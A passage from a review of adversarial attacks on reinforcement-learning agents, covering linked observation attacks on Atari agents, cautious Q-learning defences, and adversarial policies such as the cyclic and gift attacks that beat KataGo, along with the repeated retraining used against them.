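Newer methods plan further ahead by learning from records of earlier attacks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to produce each change from the recent screens, actions and earlier changes. The transformer uses several periods of history of different lengths, so that a change can both affect the next action and fit into a longer plan. A second component estimates how much more harm a change would do than usual, and guides the transformer towards the most harmful changes.

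This attack alters every screen and links its changes over time, whereas the older every-screen attack computes each change separately. The table shows the average scores of DQN agents, where a lower score means a stronger attack. With "full access" the attacker knows the agent's network, and with "no access" it has to prepare the attack on a substitute.

| Game | Attacker's access | No attack | Every screen, separately | Timed attack | Linked attack |
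|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Full | 19.8 | −20.3 | −17.9 | −21.0 |
| Pong | None | 19.8 | 18.4 | 18.1 | −18.3 |
| Breakout | Full | 355.8 | 34.3 | 57.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | None | 355.8 | 118.3 | 68.3 | 28.3 |
| Chopper Command | Full | 3,556 | 401 | 1,181 | 409 |
| Chopper Command | None | 3,556 | 2,015 | 2,754 | 569 |

When the attacker had full access to the network, the older attack was already about as strong as the linked attack in Pong and Chopper Command. In Pong, the linked attack had little room to do better, because the worst possible score is −21. The linked attack helps most when the attacker can't see the network. Without that access, the older methods barely affected the Pong agent, while the linked attack made it lose almost every point.

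He and colleagues also tested three more games. With full access, the linked attack reduced the DQN scores from 2,385 to 18 in Seaquest, from 17,891 to 51 in Qbert and from 1,005 to 60 in Space Invaders. Most of their no-access figures for these games match the full-access ones to the second decimal place, so they were probably copied by mistake.

The results don't prove that the improvement comes from linking the changes, since the new method also learned from 40,000 recorded games or episodes under attack. However, the attack got stronger when He and colleagues let it use information from further back in time. In a football simulator, they observed that the older attacks often made the player lose the ball, while the linked attack tended to make it pass to an opponent.

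In a team game, the attacker must also decide which agent to mislead. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker trained to pick one agent at each moment, and then the action by that agent that would hurt the team most. The attacker can't see the agents' networks, so it trains imitations of them and uses those to design its changes. In eight team environments, it was almost always more effective than the four other methods tested.

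### Does cautious behaviour protect an agent?

One defence is to train the agent under attack, but it is hard to choose how strong the attack should be. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible to learn, while weak ones teach the agent little. The type of attack also matters. *TCRL* (2026) trains agents against attacks in which the permitted size of each change depends on the size of the previous one. In He and colleagues' tests, a Pong agent trained under attack still scored 15.1 against the timed attack, but −10.2 against the linked attack.

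Another defence is for the agent to assume that its observation may be false. It keeps a list *M* of all the true states that fit what it has seen and done so far, and chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$\text{action} = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M} Q(m, a)$$

Here *Q(m, a)* is the agent's estimate of its total future reward after action *a* in state *m*. Suppose the agent could be in either of two places. Moving right is worth 8 in the first and −10 in the second, while moving up is worth 5 in the first and 4 in the second. If the screen shows the first place, an ordinary agent moves right. A cautious agent moves up, because the worst case for moving up is 4 instead of −10.

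An agent can use this rule while learning, while playing, or both. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) separates the two uses. Caution during play would take extra computation at every move, which the agent could avoid if caution during learning were enough.

The table shows results for CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and can score up to 500. The first attack adds random errors to the agent's readings, and the second tries 32 possible errors and uses the most harmful one.

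| Agent | No attack | Random errors | Most harmful of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| Cautious only while collecting training data | 418 | 131 | 134 |
| Cautious in training and play | 500 | 484 | 459 |
| Ordinary training, cautious play | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The last row is the most informative because the agent had no defensive training and still got a perfect score. These scores are averages over only five training runs, but a test on a five-by-five grid with 500 runs supports the same conclusion. In 89.6% of those runs, agents trained with the full cautious method had a better worst result when they played cautiously than when they played normally. Agents that were cautious only while collecting training data did about as well under attack as ordinary ones.

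Caution during play slows the agent down and can lower its score. Each decision took 34 times as long in CartPole and 7 times as long on the grid. When nobody attacked it on the grid, the cautious agent averaged −687 points, compared with 7 for an ordinary agent. It usually couldn't rule out being next to a bomb, so in about 70% of logged games it wandered until the limit of 1,000 moves. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the attacker's budget was large for such a small grid. They report that an earlier version of the method lowered scores much less on Atari, where it scored 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong without an attack.

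The protection also depends on the size of the attack. In a CartPole test with only two training runs, the cautious agent kept its perfect score at attack budgets up to the one used in the table. When that budget was doubled, the agent averaged only 140 against the worst attack.

### What "one step" means in each setting

A step is an added stone in the Go experiments, but in a sequential attack it is a moment when the agent receives a false observation.

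| Attack | What the attacker changes | Decisions affected directly | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, Go | One stone and a pass | One | Share of games with a serious error |
| Two-step, Go | One stone of each colour | One | Share of games with a serious error |
| Timed or critical point | The observation at chosen moments | One per moment | Fall in the agent's score |
| Luring | The observation at every moment until the target | One per moment | Share of attempts that end near the target |

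Each of the two Go attacks affects only one moment of a game, so a two-stone attack on KataGo is more like Sun and colleagues' single false reading in TORCS than their two-moment attack on Pong.

The success rates aren't comparable either. A Go attack needs only one success among the many altered positions it tries, and the game isn't played out afterwards. A sequential attacker has to act while the game is running, and the final score includes any recovery the agent makes. The attack budgets have no common unit, since there is no way to convert faint pixel changes into stones. Most of the Atari agents also choose their actions without search, so their failures are weak evidence about whether search would have corrected them.

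The difference between a false observation and a real change also affects defences. A cautious agent protects itself by considering which true states could lie behind what it observes. That wouldn't help KataGo with an added stone, because KataGo receives the true board and evaluates it wrongly. Nor would it help against an opponent who attacks through legal moves, who can also spread the attack over a whole game.

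## Can an opponent reach such positions by legal play, and can training prevent it?

Lan and colleagues can find positions where a program blunders, but they can't steer the program into them. Their attacks also make the program waste a turn, whereas an opponent in a real game controls only its own moves. That opponent has to find positions that the program's own play will lead to and that the program will then handle badly.

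Lan and colleagues suggest using some of the weaknesses their search finds to train an agent to play against one particular program. Wang and colleagues have trained such an opponent without using those weaknesses. They call it an adversarial policy, because it learns to beat one agent through legal moves alone and doesn't need to play well against anyone else.

### Training against a frozen copy

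KataGo learns from both sides of its games against itself. The attacker instead plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo.

The attacker also looks ahead with tree search. An ordinary program assumes that its opponent chooses moves as the program itself would. The attacker searches in the usual way on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it draws a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network.

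Suppose a trap fails against only one reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search would soon concentrate on that reply and reject the trap, but the attacker's search follows it in only about one simulation in 50, so the trap keeps a high average value.

This method requires KataGo's output for any position the attacker chooses, but not the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of KataGo can get that output. The method predicts KataGo's moves using only the network's first guess, so its predictions are imperfect when KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulates KataGo's whole search at every step, but this multiplies the computation by the number of simulations KataGo uses.

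An untrained attacker has little chance to learn how to win if it always faces a strong opponent, so training started against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or to one with more search.

### The first attack and the dispute over scoring

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022 when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, which was 0.13% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo.

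The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It held one corner and left stray stones in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the dead stones still counted, so KataGo's area didn't count as its territory and the attacker won on points.

Lan and colleagues objected that people don't normally decide a game this way. If the players remove the dead stones first, KataGo wins. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules and that they had set it to play by those rules.

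KataGo lost under the rules in force, though it could have won by capturing the stray stones before passing. But its mistake was about when to stop playing, which is weak evidence about whether it understood the stones on the board. The attack also depended on KataGo playing with almost no search. When KataGo used eight simulations per move, the attacker won 15% of games, or 88% if the attacker's own search fully simulated KataGo's.

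Wang and colleagues then prevented the trick by letting KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory that it would keep even if it passed on every later turn. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, and the researchers trained a new attacker against it.

### The cyclic attack

The new attacker wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It places a group where KataGo will surround it, which forms the ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo usually evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

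Amateurs can easily avoid this. Tseng and colleagues explain that the group inside the ring has few liberties and no way to defend itself, so KataGo only needs to capture it before the attacker captures the ring.

The scoring objection no longer applies, because captured stones leave the board under any rules. Wang and colleagues also checked that the new attacker wasn't winning through early passes. The table shows its results against KataGo without the special passing rule. The attacker used 600 simulations per move throughout.

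| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no look-ahead) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations per move. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attack's win rate at ten million comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 83%, but more search alone clearly doesn't stop the attack.

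The attacker isn't a strong Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats. Giving it more look-ahead stopped improving its results at around 600 simulations. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, which is much more than the first attacker's and about 14% of the estimate for training KataGo.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it should never beat either program. Wang and colleagues also report that Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games against it at 800 simulations.

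Lan and colleagues wrote that beating KataGo under realistic scoring was an open problem. The cyclic attack solved it in a different way from the one they had proposed. It leads KataGo into positions that expose a different weakness, and it doesn't show that an opponent could exploit positions made by adding stones.

### People can use the attack too

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacker's games. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without computer help.

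Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

These wins show that a person can learn the general plan on one program and use it against another. The attack doesn't depend on a precise sequence of moves or on access to the target program's network.

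### Training KataGo on attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way, so that its network could learn from the results whether the ring of stones survived. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as players found other versions of the attack.

This stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network when KataGo used 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations and 17.5% at 100,000, although the 17.5% comes from only 40 games. It still used a ring, but built it slightly differently.

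Tseng and colleagues tested a network from December 2023, which had received more than three times as much of this training. They found two new attacks, including another version of the cyclic attack that won 65% of games at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536.

The other, which they call the gift attack, doesn't use a ring:

1. KataGo makes an unnecessary move that lets the attacker capture two stones.
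2. KataGo needs to capture one stone in return.
3. That capture would recreate an earlier arrangement of the board, so the rules forbid it.
4. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, which costs KataGo the game.

The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this rule and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. According to Tseng and colleagues, the gift wouldn't help KataGo even if the rule didn't exist. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, far more than the 64 this network needs for superhuman play. The attack became much less effective above about 1,000 simulations.

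In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Against a network from May 2024, the gift attack's win rate at 512 simulations fell from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic version's win rate at 4,096 simulations fell from 65% to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, longer ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 simulations and 56% at 65,536. They started from the attacker that beat the May 2023 network and trained it for only 293 more GPU-days. They estimate that KataGo's own training used about 8,000 GPU-days between December 2023 and May 2024, though nearly all of that was spent on ordinary play. The attacker was still improving when they stopped training it.

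### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions cover only attacks that have already been found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the process, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo's win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

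During the defence stage, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker, a far larger share than in its official training, and the rest against itself. This made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The original network won 66% of games against the final defended one when both used 4,096 simulations.

KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each new attacker at 256 simulations, and it could still beat the earlier ones. However, it rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers were weak players.

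After the ninth round of defence, the researchers trained a final attacker. It won 59% of games at 4,096 simulations and 42% at 65,536. Like all the earlier attackers, it captured a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person who knew how to stop one could almost certainly stop them all. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise each version without learning the general rule.

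The same attacker won 36% of games at 4,096 simulations against KataGo's official December 2023 network, although it had never trained against that network. The two defences used different methods and training positions but left some of the same weakness.

The attacks also took about 18 times as much compute as the nine rounds of defence (5,114 GPU-days against 282). Some of the middle rounds produced poor attackers, which gave KataGo little to learn from. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the compute needed to find new attacks limited how many rounds they could run.

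### Changing the type of network

KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods. A ring can cover a large area, so information from opposite sides of it has to pass through many layers before the network can combine it. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is alive that fails on large groups.

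Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program only on its own games, using a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information within one layer. The program won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans at about 32,768 simulations.

The original cyclic attacker, which had not trained against this program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 simulations. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 simulations. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network.

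The transformer had only 16 layers, so a deeper one might do better. But it also failed on small boards, where a ring covers less distance. On an 11 by 11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a position with a ring in which Black was winning. At 512 simulations, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, but correctly gave White only 1.7% when they swapped one stone to break the ring. With 2,048 simulations, it evaluated the original position correctly too.

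The attacker used more compute relative to its opponent here than in the other tests. Its full training took 2,632 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. Most of the 2,632 went into training the original attacker, and the extra training against the transformer took 409.

Combining the two designs has given better results, though in an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary ten-block convolutional network with one in which three of the blocks were transformers. Each network played the original cyclic attacker 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The ordinary network lost 70.4% of its games and the mixed one lost 23.9%.

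Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's official training also stopped the old attacker but then failed against new ones, so the lower rate may not last. The test doesn't show whether the attacker could have led the mixed network into such a ring from an empty board.

Self-play can't be the only way a network acquires this weakness. Both networks in this comparison learned from a million human games, and the ordinary one still lost most of its games. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions, but rings like these are presumably rare in human games too.

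### How much protection did the defences give?

The table shows the attackers' win rates after each defence, at three levels of search by the defended program. A dash means Tseng and colleagues give no figure in their summary of results.

| Defence | Attack | 512 simulations | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | — | — |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, new inner shape | — | 65% | 27% |
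| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | — | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker in the series | — | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker, many exposed stones | 81% | 4% | — |
| Nine rounds | New attacker, early passes | 91% | 5% | — |
| Transformer | Cyclic, retrained | — | — | 78% |

The two new attackers in the nine-round test show where the defence helped most. Tseng and colleagues trained both without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from an early version of the original attacker that hadn't yet learned to build rings, but it still learned to build them.

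That attacker leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture. Late in the game, it threatens to cut KataGo's ring in two. KataGo connects the ring, but that move fills the ring's last liberty, and the attacker captures the whole group. KataGo could have avoided this by capturing one of the exposed stones instead.

This attack used less than 5% of the computation that went into training KataGo, and it won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Over the same increase, the win rate of the other new attacker, which passes on its first few turns, fell from 91% to 5%. The original cyclic attack had kept winning at much higher amounts of search, so the defence made an effective attack harder to find.

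That drop supports only limited conclusions. The final attacker in the nine-round series also trained against no more than 512 simulations, yet it won 42% of games at 65,536. The two new attackers failed at high search, but another attack on the same network succeeded. It is hard to predict whether longer training would have improved the new attackers, since the original attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before its win rate rose suddenly.

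The gift attacker and the two new ones still won between 13% and 29% of their games when they used no search, so using slightly more search wasn't the only reason the attackers won at 512 simulations.

KataGo's official training also made some attacks harder for people. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 simulations with the new inner shape. Pelrine could reproduce the gift attack only when KataGo played without look-ahead, and failed several times at 256 and 512 simulations. The larger ring was much easier, and Pelrine used it to beat the same network at 4,096 simulations on the third attempt. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 simulations.

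### Would training on added stones work?

Lan and colleagues propose training a better program on the many examples their search finds. There seems to be no published test of this idea, but the defences against adversarial policies suggest what might happen.

KataGo would probably learn to handle a fixed collection of altered positions, just as it learned to stop the gift attack. But the search stops after one success per game, so the collection would include few of the hundreds of thousands of possible alterations. A program could learn the right answers for those examples and still fail when the stones are somewhere else. Testing it on the same examples would make it look much safer than it was. A fair test would repeat the whole search against the retrained program, on games it wasn't trained on.

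An important advantage of training on added stones would be that new attacks take little computing time to find. In the nine-round experiment, each new attacker took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days to train. By the earlier estimate, the hardest of the main searches against KataGo's bare network takes about two minutes per game on a consumer graphics card, excluding the work of listing harmless stones, so a thousand games would take less than a day and a half. Researchers could therefore run many more rounds, which Tseng and colleagues would like to do with cyclic attacks. The advantage is smaller if the program uses search, because the attack then takes much longer.

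The program would also need the right answers to learn from. If KataGo continued playing from an altered position, its search might miss the best move for the same reason that the attack worked, and training could reinforce the mistake. Training could instead use the move that Lan and colleagues' method identifies as good on both the original and altered boards.

Even if the training worked, it might not help against cyclic attacks, because a program can learn to ignore a wasted move without learning to recognise that a ring of stones is in danger. Researchers should also compare the training with the reordering defence, which made KataGo's bare network harder to fool without new training.

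### KataGo since 2024

The newest network in these tests is from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a lot since then. According to KataGo's training website, the July 2026 release was the first official one to support transformers, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The main training run began switching to them in late August.

The earlier transformer test gives some reason to doubt that this change alone will remove the weakness. But that transformer was small and had no training on attack positions, so its 78% loss rate is a poor predictor of the new networks' loss rate. The announcements don't discuss robustness, and nobody seems to have published an attack on KataGo networks from 2025 or 2026.

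Recent comments and results from professional players don't fill this gap. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in a series in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap, and there is no sign that he used an exploit. In August 2026, Ke Jie spoke about beating Go programs with disorderly play. That resembles the idea behind these attacks, but it would take a series of even games to show whether it works against the new networks.
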